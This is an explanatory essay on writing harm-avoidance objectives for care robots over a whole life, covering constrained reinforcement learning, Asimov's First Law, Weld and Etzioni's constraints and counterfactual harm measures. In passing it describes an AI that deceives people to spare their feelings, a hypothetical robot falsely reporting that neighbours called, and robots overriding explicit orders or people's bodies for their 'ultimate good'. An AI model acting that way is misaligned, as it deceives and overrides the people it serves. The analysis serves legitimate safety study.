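# Specifying harm to humans over whole lives in robot objectives

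## What a harm-avoidance objective is and what changes when it covers a whole life

A harm-avoidance objective is a mathematical function that scores a robot's behaviour and lowers the score for harm to people. Engineers usually write one for a single task, or even for a single contact between a robot arm and a person, where the harm is a bruise or a fall and shows within seconds. But a machine that works beside someone for a decade can leave her weaker or more dependent without hurting her on any particular day. A designer who wants the objective to cover this gradual harm has to settle questions that don't arise in a single short task, such as passing a cup.

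### Fetching a cup

Suppose a person asks a robot to bring her a cup from the kitchen. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn, treats a task as a goal plus constraints on reaching it. The goal is the cup in her hand, and the constraint is that the arm hits nobody on the way. The designer turns both into numbers, so delivering the cup might add 10 points and hitting a person might subtract 100. The *objective* is the function that combines these numbers, and the robot's software searches for behaviour that makes its value as large as possible. The result is a *policy*, a rule for picking an action in each situation, such as slowing down whenever someone stands within reach of the arm.

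An *episode* is one bounded run of the task. It begins with the robot at its charging station and ends when the cup arrives or time runs out. Someone then puts the cup back, and the score and any count of safety violations usually return to zero. The *horizon* is how far into the future the objective counts consequences. For the cup task it might be a minute, which would exclude a bruise that appears the next morning. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a consequence's weight once for each step of delay, so a blow one step ahead has weight γ and a blow two steps ahead has weight γ².

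Designers often keep harm in a separate account with a cap on it, instead of subtracting it from the points for the cup. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) sets out the standard form:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b$$

π is the policy, r is the reward at step t, c is the safety cost at that step, b is the cap, and 𝔼 is the average over all possible runs. In many tasks, the cost is undiscounted and the cap applies to its sum over an episode.

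Either way, the cap applies to an average, so individual episodes can exceed it. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives a simple example with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average is 10, so it passes, although one episode in ten reaches four times the budget. Keeping the total within budget also doesn't make each action safe. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes checking every action just before the robot takes it, against a threshold computed partly from how much of the budget and the horizon remain. The budget and these checks all apply within a single episode.

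### Ten years of zeros

Suppose a home-care robot spends ten years with a woman who is 80 when it arrives and whose daughter also cares for her. The objective rewards finished chores and penalises falls, collisions and rough handling. Each day is one episode. Training soon produces a policy in which the robot does everything for her. It fetches her cup, carries the laundry, cooks, and goes up and down the stairs so that she never has to. She cannot trip on the rug while she sits in her chair, and each day's harm score is zero.

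Suppose the sitting also weakens her slightly, too little to notice from one day to the next. After about ten years, she cannot get out of the chair alone. She has stopped visiting the neighbours, and a fall would be far more serious than it would have been at 80. The total harm recorded over the whole period is still zero, because each of the roughly 3,650 daily entries is zero.

Replacing the daily reset with a ten-year horizon would not have caught the decline, because the cost function has no entry for lost strength and the total is zero over any horizon. Gao and colleagues make a similar point about a robot that washes a cup. The right scrubbing motions do not establish that the cup is clean, so cleanliness needs its own observable test. A test of strength would still miss the decline if the robot compared the woman each evening only with how she was that morning. Even a test that tracked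 her strength over years would leave the designer with a trade-off. A policy that lets her carry her own cup does worse on the daily score every day, so the designer would have to specify how much extra risk of a fall today is worth accepting so that she can still walk in five years.

Robots already do parts of this job in homes and care centres. In a New Hampshire apartment, a wheeled robot called Stretch 4 prompts a man with dementia to exercise, eat lunch and drink water, according to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026). In April, 1X (2026) began full-scale production in California of NEO, a humanoid for ordinary households. But SMARTmania's Czech report *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* says that NEO can do only basic chores alone, and that a company employee steers it remotely through unfamiliar ones. In Singapore, The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle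 with seniors at care centres in Singapore* reported that the organisers of a study of companion robots with around 70 older people planned to run it for about six months, a twentieth of the time in the invented case.

### Asimov's law and a robot that lied

The question of how to forbid a robot to harm people came from science fiction. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Laws of Robotics*, Isaac Asimov introduced his First Law in the story "Liar!" in May 1941 and stated all three laws in "Runaround" in March 1942. Under the First Law, a robot "may not injure a human being" or, "through inaction, allow a ...". Neither clause mentions time, but the inaction clause widens a robot's duties so much that Asimov later wrote a story about robots built without it. The Second Law requires robots to obey human orders and the Third requires them to protect their own existence, and each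 gives way to the laws above it.

The plot of "Liar!" depends on that omission. A manufacturing accident has produced Herbie, a robot that can read minds and so knows exactly how each answer will make its hearer feel. Herbie tells Susan Calvin, the company's robot psychologist, that the colleague she loves is in love with her. It tells the mathematician Bogert that Lanning, the director, has resigned, because Bogert would like that to be true. In the version reprinted in *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950), Calvin is the first to see why Herbie lies, and she leads her colleagues to the reason by asking them what kind of harm the First Law covers. One of them replies that it covers any kind, and she asks whether that includes hurt feelings and dashed hopes.

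Each of Herbie's lies is the best available answer if only harm during the conversation counts. If the horizon extends a few days, to when Calvin learns the truth, lying to her is the worse choice. Better sensing would not have helped, because Herbie could already measure present distress perfectly. Asimov Reviews, a site of commentary on Asimov's fiction, lists the balance between long-term and short-term needs among the reasons the Three Laws cannot work.

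Calvin then takes her revenge by exploiting a second gap in the law. The scientists want to know what went wrong in Herbie's assembly, but it would hurt their pride if a machine told them, and also if the machine knew and kept silent. She repeats this dilemma until Herbie breaks down. The First Law does not distinguish between amounts of harm, so it gives no ranking when every option hurts someone a little.

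Other Asimov stories do allow such trades. Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, reads the fiction as a series of thought experiments in design. He cites the robot nursemaid Robbie, who snatches a girl from the path of a tractor so fast that he knocks the breath out of her. Robbie accepts a small harm now to prevent a large one a second later, which is the reverse of Herbie's trade. Clarke also quotes a character in the later novels who cynically rewords the First Law to let robots hurt people wherever they can prove that it serves those people's "ultimate good". A robot that considers only the current conversation will tell comforting lies. If it considers decades instead, it can justify almost anything it does today, and the longer the forecast, the harder it is for anyone to check.

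### Harm as a condition to leave alone or put back

Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, computer scientists at the University of Washington, took the First Law up as an engineering problem. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, begin with two agents that follow orders and do damage. A construction robot fills a pothole and leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on the highway. A software agent brings disk use below 90 per cent by deleting irreplaceable files. Their paper poses four questions:

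1. How should one formalise the notion of harm?
2. How can an agent avoid harmful actions without an unmanageable amount of computation?
3. How should it resolve a conflict between its goals and the need to avoid harm?
4. When should it prevent a human from harming herself?

For the first, they propose two kinds of constraint on a plan, which is a finite list of actions. W₀ is the state of the world when the user gives the command, Wⱼ is the state after the j-th action, and Wₙ is the state at the end. C is a condition, such as "this file exists or has a backup on tape", and G is the user's goal.

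- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C holds in W₀, then it holds in every Wⱼ from the first action to the last.
- **restore(C)**: if C holds in W₀, then it holds in Wₙ, unless G itself requires C to be false.

The answer to the third question is a strict order of priority. A dont-disturb constraint outranks the user's goal, so the agent refuses an order it can carry out only by deleting the files. The goal outranks restore, so the agent obeys an order even if doing so leaves some mess behind.

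Their method for the second question is a test that the planner runs before it adds any action. The test compares each effect of the action with each dont-disturb constraint. If the two conflict, the planner can sometimes show that the effect changes nothing, or prevent the effect. It can also add a step that keeps the condition true, such as copying the file to tape before deleting it. If none of these works, it drops the action and looks for another way. The time for each test grows only with the number of effects times the size of the constraints, but the whole search for a safe plan can still take a long time.

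The formalism can express only two things about time: that a condition holds throughout the plan, or that it holds at the end. That is enough for many of the requirements on a robot in a home. The care robot's designer could write that it must never block the stairs, and that it must have put the walking frame back beside the chair by the time it finishes.

Weld and Etzioni's constraints miss the slow decline of the woman's strength for several reasons. The conditions are either true or false, so a loss of strength too small to notice doesn't count as a change. The designer could pick a threshold and protect the condition "she can climb the stairs", but Weld and Etzioni also assume that the agent is the only cause of change and that every action comes with a complete list of its effects. "She will be weaker in three years" is not among the listed effects of fetching a cup, and a world that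 changes only when the agent acts cannot include a body that weakens from disuse. The reference point causes the most serious problem over ten years, because each command starts a new plan with a new W₀. Once she can no longer climb the stairs, the condition is false at the start of every later plan, so neither constraint applies to it.

Weld and Etzioni decided against a utility function over states of the world, which could force a planner to examine every possible plan to find the best one, and against a full logic of time, which they judged elegant but computationally intractable. Of their own assumptions, they considered a static world and complete information the most important to weaken. They answered the fourth question only in part, by proposing that constraints also name whose actions they cover, so that an agent could guard against a person's own mistakes. They doubted that users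 would tolerate such an agent. It would have no record of what the person is trying to do, and it might turn down useful work to spend all its time looking for dangers it could prevent.

Thirty years later, *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024) rewrote the First Law as an objective with an explicit horizon. It uses active inference, a theory in which an agent acts on a probabilistic model of the world that also contains its preferences. Harm to a person is measured by how badly her situation fits the world as she expects and wants it to be, and the robot favours actions likely to keep that measure low. The paper grants that serving her wellbeing in the short term can differ greatly from serving it in the long term. It takes the horizon from the robot's estimate of how far ahead she looks. For a woman who thinks from week to week, that reproduces the original problem.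 The paper concedes that it may be right to protect people from events they cannot foresee but would mind when they came. It also predicts that a robot looking after several people would use the longest horizon among them, which in the example would be the daughter's. The scheme remains conceptual because it depends on agents that can infer other people's models of the world, and nobody had built such agents as of 2024.

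### What the designer has to choose

When the objective covers a whole life, the designer needs a *baseline* against which to compare the woman's actual condition. Using her strength on the day the robot arrived would count her ageing as harm done by the robot, since she would probably be weaker at 90 than at 80 with any robot or none. The designer must also choose what to measure. Strength, pain, contentment and the ability to leave the house can change in different directions, and some are dangerous to optimise. Asimov Reviews cites Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots operate on people, if necessary, to make them incapable of dissatisfaction with the service.

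The designer then has to combine the losses over time into one total. Nine good years and a wretched tenth may or may not be better than ten middling ones, but any formula commits the designer to an answer. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) designed an objective meant to protect people's power to reach their goals. They had to decide separately how to combine that power across people, across time and across uncertain outcomes, and they derived much of the result from stated principles. They chose the simplest workable formula for how a person's prospects of reaching a goal shrink with delay, because they found the principles that would settle it hard to defend or cumbersome.

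The woman may also prefer to be waited on. If she understands that she will decline as a result and wants it anyway, the decline is at least partly her own choice, and a robot needs a justification for withholding the cup for her own good. *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* describes a robot that would do what left people better off even against their explicit orders. For that reason, the paper suggests limiting what such agents can do until they understand well enough what benefits people. The woman's daughter is affected too, because someone has to keep an eye on her mother if she walks to the kitchen by herself, and a robot that does everything may let the daughter keep her job.

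The last change is in how far the robot's responsibility extends. For ten years the robot carried cups for the woman, at her request, while her muscles wasted from causes that include her age, her chair and her doctor's advice or lack of it. It never pushed or dropped her, so it has arguably done nothing wrong under the first clause of Asimov's law, which forbids injuring a human. But it may have failed her every day under the second clause, which forbids allowing a human to come to harm through inaction.

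## Harmed compared with what

The care robot harmed the woman only if she is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Nobody can observe that alternative, because she lived through the decade once, with one robot. A designer who wants the objective to penalise harm therefore needs to model a life she did not lead, and has to decide whether in that life she has no robot, has a better robot, or keeps the strength she had at 80.

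### Causal models and the default action

A causal model is a list of variables, most of which have an equation that computes them from the variables that directly influence them. Suppose the woman's strength next month depends on her strength now, on how much she walks, and on her constitution, a background factor that nobody measures. How much she walks depends on whether the robot fetches things for her. To predict the effect of a change, the modeller sets "robot fetches things" to "no", leaves the other equations alone and recomputes the variables that depend on it. Statisticians call this an intervention.

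A counterfactual takes one more step, in which the modeller first estimates the background factors from what actually happened. If the woman declined faster than her lack of walking would explain, her constitution is probably poor. The modeller then keeps that estimate, changes the robot's action and recomputes the outcome. The result applies to this woman, whereas an ordinary prediction applies to women of 80 in general.

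Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned this procedure into a measure of harm. They start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, on which an act harms a person if she would have been better off without it. (The account needs a person who exists either way, so it has trouble with people who would not otherwise exist.) "Without it" is vague, so they compare the act with a *default action*, ā, which the designer has to name. It could be a placebo, the standard treatment or doing nothing. The harm is then

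$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here a is the act, x the circumstances, y the actual outcome, and y* an outcome the default action might have produced. U is the person's utility, a number for how good an outcome is for her. The formula takes the probability-weighted average of how much better each y* would have been for her than y. Any y* worse for her than y counts as zero here and goes into a separate sum, the benefit.

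The objective subtracts this harm from utility:

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

Richens and colleagues prove that the expected utility of an act, minus that of the default, equals the act's expected benefit minus its expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility will therefore accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. An agent with a *harm aversion* of λ needs 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

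Richens and colleagues use an investor called Alice to show how harm aversion differs from ordinary caution. She has put $80 into the stock market and expects a return of $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and give back her $80. An assistant that maximises her average return multiplies the investment by 20, which turns a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. A risk-averse assistant subtracts a penalty for variation, but no size of penalty makes it take the certain $10. It would shrink or cancel the investment instead, because the penalty applies to the market's swings as well as any that the assistant adds. A harm-averse assistant whose default is to leave the investment alone never lowers her expected return, and it takes the $10 once λ, the weight it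 gives to harm, reaches about 12.

Similarly, in the woman's home, if the objective penalises every variation in outcomes, the robot has a reason to keep her in her chair, since walking sometimes ends in a fall. If it penalises only what the robot makes worse compared with leaving her alone, her ordinary risk of tripping on the way to the kitchen adds nothing to the penalty.

### What outcome data cannot settle

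Richens and colleagues call an objective *factual* if the designer can compute it from the act, the circumstances and the outcome alone. The rewards and safety costs for fetching a cup are factual. An act does needless harm if another available act would do at least as much good on average with less expected harm. Their main theorem is that, for any factual objective, some change in the environment makes the best-scoring policy do needless harm, even if the system retrains in the changed environment. The proof assumes that there are a default act and two others, and that no act's worst result is better than another's best.

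Suppose half of patients would survive with no drug, and 80 per cent survive on either drug A or drug B. Suppose also that B kills 10 per cent of patients who would have lived untreated. The survival figures for A are consistent with two cases. In the first, everyone who dies on A would have died anyway, so A harms nobody and is the less harmful drug. In the second, everyone who dies on A would have lived untreated, so A harms 20 per cent and B is less harmful. The outcome data are identical in both cases, so a factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both and is wrong in at least one.

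The theorem shows that such a world exists, but not that a robot is likely to end up in one. If the two worlds produce the same outcome data, a harm-averse system cannot use that data to tell them apart either, so it needs a causal model, for instance of why some patients react badly to A. Richens and colleagues concede that designers are unlikely to have an accurate model in complex domains, and suggest that designers could then assume the largest amount of harm consistent with the data.

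They tested the objective on doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, using a model fitted to pooled results from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in a patient's symptoms, and the default was no drug. The dose with the largest average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and with λ at 100 the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, small gains in average effect came with large increases in expected harm. Giving up 0.2 per cent of the average effect halved the expected harm, and giving up 2 per cent cut it by 90 per cent.

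Harm in this experiment means that a patient's symptoms improve less on the drug than they would have without it, so side effects are not counted. The figures also depend on an assumption about how the same patient would respond to different doses, which a comparison between groups of patients cannot confirm. In a second test, Richens and colleagues altered the model so that untreated patients varied widely and higher doses made them more alike. A risk-averse rule, which had chosen less harmful doses in the original model, now chose a dose that was less effective and more harmful than the one with the largest average effect.

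### A default level of wellbeing

Comparing what happened with a single alternative gives odd results when a second misfortune would have followed anyway, or when the agent has only declined to do a favour. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) illustrates both problems with stories about Batman. In the first, which philosophers would call a case of *pre-emption*, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died even without the heart attack, so on a simple comparison it did him no harm. In the second, a case of omission, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on a simple comparison Batman has harmed him.

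Their alternative uses a *default utility*, d, a level of wellbeing below which an outcome can count as harm. The companion paper, *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), gives the amount:

$$\text{harm}=\max\big(0,\;\min(d,\,u(o'))-u(o)\big)$$

u(o) is the utility of what happened and u(o′) is the utility of the outcome under an alternative act. The formula applies only if choosing this act over the alternative caused the actual outcome. If there are several alternatives, the largest result counts.

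By this standard, Batman does not harm Robin by not giving him the golf clubs. Robin had no reason to expect them, so his default is life without new clubs, and he is no worse off than that. If Robin were Batman's long-serving caddy and had received a set every season, his default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about a waiter who gets no tip. The loss is the same everywhere, but it counts as harm in the United States because he could count on a tip there, unlike in much of Europe.

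The simple test of causation, whether the outcome would have been different without the act, is inadequate for cases of pre-emption. Halpern's test lets the modeller remove the act while holding other facts as they really were. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If the modeller holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. Care robots would often raise the same problem, because much of what might injure a woman in her eighties would have happened sooner or later anyway. If a robot drops her and breaks her hip a week before she would have broken it herself, comparing her condition a year later with what it would have been without the drop would show no harm.

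Richens and colleagues also handle these cases, but differently. For the golf clubs, they make keeping the clubs the default action, and they note that the default would be different for a shop clerk who withholds clubs from a customer who has paid. For pre-emption, they count only the harm the act does directly to the victim and leave out its effect on the second threat. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom, because there is no rule for when to leave out an effect. But their own theory has no rule for setting d either, which they regard as a strength because reasonable people can disagree about what a person is entitled to expect.

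The more permissive test of causation also has a drawback. In a counterexample from Richens and colleagues, an officer leaves a soldier to drown. One enemy sharpshooter will kill the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will kill him if the officer does not. The soldier will die either way, but the test lets a modeller hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and then a rescue would have worked. The officer therefore counts as having harmed the soldier, although at most he failed to help.

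Beckers and colleagues accept a similar result for a self-driving car. The car finds a stationary vehicle in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures the driver, Bob. Hitting the vehicle would have injured him more severely. On their definition, the car harmed him, because the modeller may hold fixed the fact that the collision never took place. They also define strict harm, which excludes cases where the alternative would have been worse, and the manufacturer relies on this exclusion in its defence. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him and that he would have swerved around the vehicle. If he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him, provided that the manufacturer included alerting him in the model's list of the car's possible acts.

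### Two treatments with the same survival rate

The definitions also give different numbers for a medical example that Richens and colleagues introduced. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, and both groups of researchers think this is because it does less harm.

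Richens and colleagues measure harm by comparison with leaving the patient untreated. Suppose that three things are unrelated among 100 patients: whether they would recover untreated, whether treatment 1 works on them, and whether they can tolerate treatment 2. If all 100 received treatment 1, 20 would die, but all 20 would have died untreated, so the treatment harms nobody. If all 100 received treatment 2, 20 would also die, but half of them would have lived untreated, so it harms 10.

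Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every alternative at once and use the utility of being cured as the default. Treatment 1 harms 16 of the 20 patients who die on it, because treatment 2 would have saved them. The other four would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 2 harms all 20 patients who die on it, because it kills them before the disease can. Even those whom the disease would have killed count as harmed, as Batman did.

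Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. A doctor who wanted only to minimise harm would then prefer doing nothing to treatment 2, although 50 patients would die instead of 20. But the objective of Richens and colleagues also counts utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, doing nothing scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, where λ is the weight given to harm, so treatment 2 scores higher as long as λ is below 3. The objection holds when λ is larger. With λ at 100, as in the drug-dose experiment, letting 50 patients die scores higher than a treatment that kills 10 who would have lived.

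Richens and colleagues object in turn that their rivals judge treatment 1 by the best option for each patient, which a doctor cannot know beforehand. Treatment 1 never leaves anyone worse off than no treatment would. They argue that in medicine, people would usually call it less beneficial for some patients rather than harmful. It is also odd that, by the rivals' standard, the harm from treatment 1 would drop from 16 patients to none if treatment 2 did not exist. By the same reasoning, giving a robot a new skill could increase the harm it does whenever it doesn't use the skill.

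### Averages in place of individuals

Some statisticians prefer not to compare a patient with an unobservable version of herself. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish *counterfactual harm*, in which a particular patient does worse than she would have done under the alternative, from *interventionist harm*, in which patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average. A randomised trial measures those averages, but it can usually only put limits on counterfactual harm, because each patient is in only one arm. The figure of 10 per cent for treatment 2 depends on the assumption that an allergy to it is unrelated to the ability to recover untreated. Without that assumption, the survival rates are consistent with any figure from 0 to 20 per cent.

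Sarvet and Stensrud argue that medicine may already use the interventionist idea of harm. A doctor who prescribes a new drug that did as well as the old one in trials has met the standard of care, even if the new drug kills some patients the old one would have saved.

On this view, the two treatments are equally good and both are better than no treatment. The designer gives up the distinction doctors seem to make between a patient who dies of the disease and one who dies of the drug. The distinction would matter again only if someone found a way to identify the allergic patients beforehand, because treatment 2 would then be worse than no treatment for that group.

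Using average effects instead of counterfactuals to detect harm may lose less than it appears to. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, re-examine an invented case in which Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl had argued that only counterfactual reasoning could detect harm. Treatment lowers the death rate among the men in this case by 28 percentage points on average, but raises it by 70 points among those who would not have chosen it. Once the analysis includes what each man would have chosen, the averages reveal the harm and which men suffer it. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that, for a single treatment and a yes-or-no outcome, both approaches detect harm from the same data in exactly the same cases. They do not claim that both approaches give the harm equal weight.

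Counting the people harmed can produce a contradiction when there are several treatments and more than two outcomes. In *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) invent three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis. They number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best).

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
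| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Between a half and two-thirds of patients do better on strong antibiotics than with no treatment. Between a half and two-thirds also do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But between two-thirds and five-sixths do better with no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches treatments whenever at least as many patients gain as lose would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, leaving most patients worse off than with no treatment.

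The circle arises because the rule counts how many people are harmed and ignores how badly. A patient saved from death counts for as much as one spared some nausea. Sawant and Stensrud recommend giving each outcome a utility and comparing averages, which is the interventionist approach. Each option then has a single number, so the ranking cannot be circular. But the ranking depends heavily on the utilities. If the designer uses the numbers 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. If both kinds of recovery score far above every form of the disease, strong antibiotics come first and no treatment last. If the outcomes stay in the same order but latent tuberculosis scores close to recovery, the ranking is reversed.

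The circle does not affect the objective of Richens and colleagues, because their formula includes the size of each loss. The default action causes no harm relative to itself, and harm can only lower the score of any other action. An agent therefore leaves the default only for an action with higher expected utility, and a series of such switches can never return to the start. The tuberculosis case still shows a danger in updating the baseline after every decision. Each switch looked acceptable compared with the previous treatment, and nobody compared the last treatment with the original condition.

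### A baseline that moves with the person

Over a long enough time, a person's own expectations can move the baseline. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a doctor can prescribe medication that keeps a patient stable without curing him, with utility 0.5. Surgery would cure him completely, with utility 1, or kill him, with utility 0. Suppose the chance of death is 10 per cent. If the patient regards anything short of full health as unacceptable, d is 1. Beckers and colleagues then put the expected harm at 0.5 for medication and 0.1 for surgery, so the less harmful choice is surgery. (A strict use of their formula, which caps the comparison at what the alternative would have achieved, gives 0.45 and 0.05 and the same choice.)

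Now suppose that the patient has grown used to the medication, so that 0.5 becomes a reasonable default. Medication now does no harm, and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05. The choice has reversed, although the operation is as safe and effective as before. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage of their approach, because it captures the idea that nobody should risk a disaster when an acceptable result is certain. They also cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people faced with the same gambles chose differently in high-value and low-value settings.

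The reversal is more troubling when the robot that applies the baseline also shaped the patient's expectations, because an objective that uses this baseline rewards the robot for lowering them. After three years in her chair, the woman may regard sitting as normal. An exercise programme then carries a small risk of leaving her worse off than her new default, while continued sitting counts as harmless.

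To compare baselines, suppose her mobility is 70 on a scale from 0 to 100 when the robot arrives. With a robot that does everything for her, it is 65, 60 and 55 at the end of the first three years. With no robot, it would have been 60, 50 and 40, perhaps because she would have fallen on the stairs. With a robot that coaches her through exercises, it would have been 68, 66 and 64. The table adds up the yearly shortfalls from each baseline and counts years above the baseline as zero.

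| Baseline | Robot that does everything | Robot that coaches | No robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her starting level | 5 + 10 + 15 = 30 | 2 + 4 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 20 + 30 = 60 |
| Her level a year earlier | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |
| Life with no robot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Life with the coaching robot | 3 + 6 + 9 = 18 | 0 | 8 + 16 + 24 = 48 |

If we measure from her starting level, the robot that does everything has caused 30 points of harm. This baseline ranks the three options sensibly, but the total includes the decline caused by her ageing. If the designer caps total harm at 10 points, even the coaching robot exceeds the cap. A company that compared its robots by this score would get the best scores by sending them to people who are not about to decline and avoiding the people who most need help.

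The total falls to 15 if each year is compared with the year before. This baseline is the yearly equivalent of Weld and Etzioni's starting state, which reset with every command. If a person's level never rises, her yearly drops add up to her starting level minus her final level, regardless of when the losses occur. The baseline therefore gives a robot no reason to delay a loss that will come anyway. A robot that let her level fall from 70 to 55 in the first year and kept it there would also score 15, although she would have spent most of the three years in a worse condition.

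Compared with no robot, the robot has done no harm. This baseline is the closest to a medical trial with an untreated group, and it avoids blaming the robot for the effects of age. But any outcome better than neglect counts as zero harm, even if the robot let her drop to 61, 51 and 41. The utility term in V would still favour coaching, but harm aversion would add nothing to it, however large λ was. A pessimistic forecast of her life alone also makes the robot look less harmful, and nobody can check that forecast once she has the robot. Auditing is harder still if the robot learns its own forecast. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) reports that outsiders can only approximately infer, from an AI system's behaviour, its own estimate of the harm it will do relative to a baseline.

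"No robot" can also mean either that the robot never came or that it leaves today. Suppose the daughter has stopped cooking for her mother and the neighbours no longer look in, because the robot does it all. Removing the robot now would be far worse for the woman than never having had one. If the designer uses removal as the default, the robot seems more beneficial each time it replaces someone who used to help her.

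Only the comparison with the coaching robot counts the missed exercise as harm, for a total of 18 points. It rewards a robot for doing what it could. It also treats a failure to provide the best available care as harm, as Beckers and colleagues do with treatment 1. If a newer robot could have kept her at 69, 68 and 67, the total would rise to 24 even though her own robot had done nothing differently. A life with no robot would have scored 48, but a robot that never arrives gets no score, so a manufacturer worried about its record might prefer not to supply one.

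Even after choosing the right alternative, the designer has to decide when the comparison starts. Richens and colleagues sketch a version of their objective for a series of decisions. Each step compares the chosen act with the default act, starting from the person's present state. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise defines harm at each time step, relative to another act available at that step. Suppose the woman would lose 2 points a year with coaching, from whatever level she had reached, and 5 with the robot that does everything. The yearly comparison then gives 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 points, half of the 18 in the table. By the third year she is 9 points below where coaching would have left her, but that year's comparison counts only 3 of them because its starting state already includes the other 6.

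The formula of Beckers and colleagues is a compromise between some of these baselines, because it uses the lower of the default utility d and what an alternative would have achieved. If d is her starting level of 70 and the coaching robot is the best alternative, the yearly comparison is with 68, 66 and 64, and the total is again 18. Losses that nobody could have prevented are not counted. If the designer instead sets d at 60, perhaps because she can still manage the stairs at that level, the total is only 5, all of it in the third year. The robot can then let her decline from 70 to 60 without penalty. If d follows what she has grown used to, by the fourth year 55 is her normal condition, and the objective no longer counts it as a loss.

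## What counts as a loss in a person's life

Each formula for harm contains a number, U, for how good an outcome is for the person. In the worked examples, U stood for survival, relief from symptoms or a mobility score. None of these is enough for a whole life, because a woman can keep her mobility but lose her friends. Philosophers use the word *wellbeing* for what is good for a person in itself, and not just as a means to something else. A designer who chooses what U measures for a ten-year objective adopts some theory of wellbeing, even if only by default.

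### Comfortable and dependent

The woman is now 88 and has spent eight years with the robot that does everything. She is warm, well fed and seldom in pain, and she enjoys most of her days. She cannot leave the house without the robot, and she no longer sees her neighbours. Whether she has lost anything depends on the theory of well-being used to judge her life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes the standard division of these theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

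For a hedonist, wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. On this view, the woman's weak legs are a loss only if they bring her pain, boredom or loneliness, now or later. Robert Nozick objected by imagining a machine that gives people whatever experiences they value most, such as writing a great novel, without their knowing they are plugged in. He thought plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things, not merely feel as if they were doing them. A robot that maximised the woman's pleasure could falsely tell her every evening that the neighbours had called and sent their love. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so hedonists also have reason to encourage the attitude that makes the machine repellent.

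Economists moved from pleasure to desire partly because pleasure is hard to measure, whereas anyone can observe choices. They inferred how people ranked their options from what those people chose, and represented the rankings with "utility functions". On the simplest desire theory, the woman is better off whenever she gets what she currently wants, so every cup the robot brings is a gain. Derek Parfit's counterexample is a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning. The supply is free and never runs out, so an addict satisfies an extra desire each day, yet nobody has any obvious reason to start. Similarly, if the care robot carries everything until the woman has to ask for every cup, it satisfies more of her requests even though she has become less able.

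A desire theorist can avoid this by giving priority to people's desires about their lives as a whole. If the woman most wanted, at 80, to stay independent, she has lost something important. But people sometimes want the life they have because they know no other, so some theorists count only desires that would survive full information. Even on that version, making her walk up and down the stairs isn't good for her just because she would want it if she were better informed. If she has no such desire now, the exercise satisfies none of her desires.

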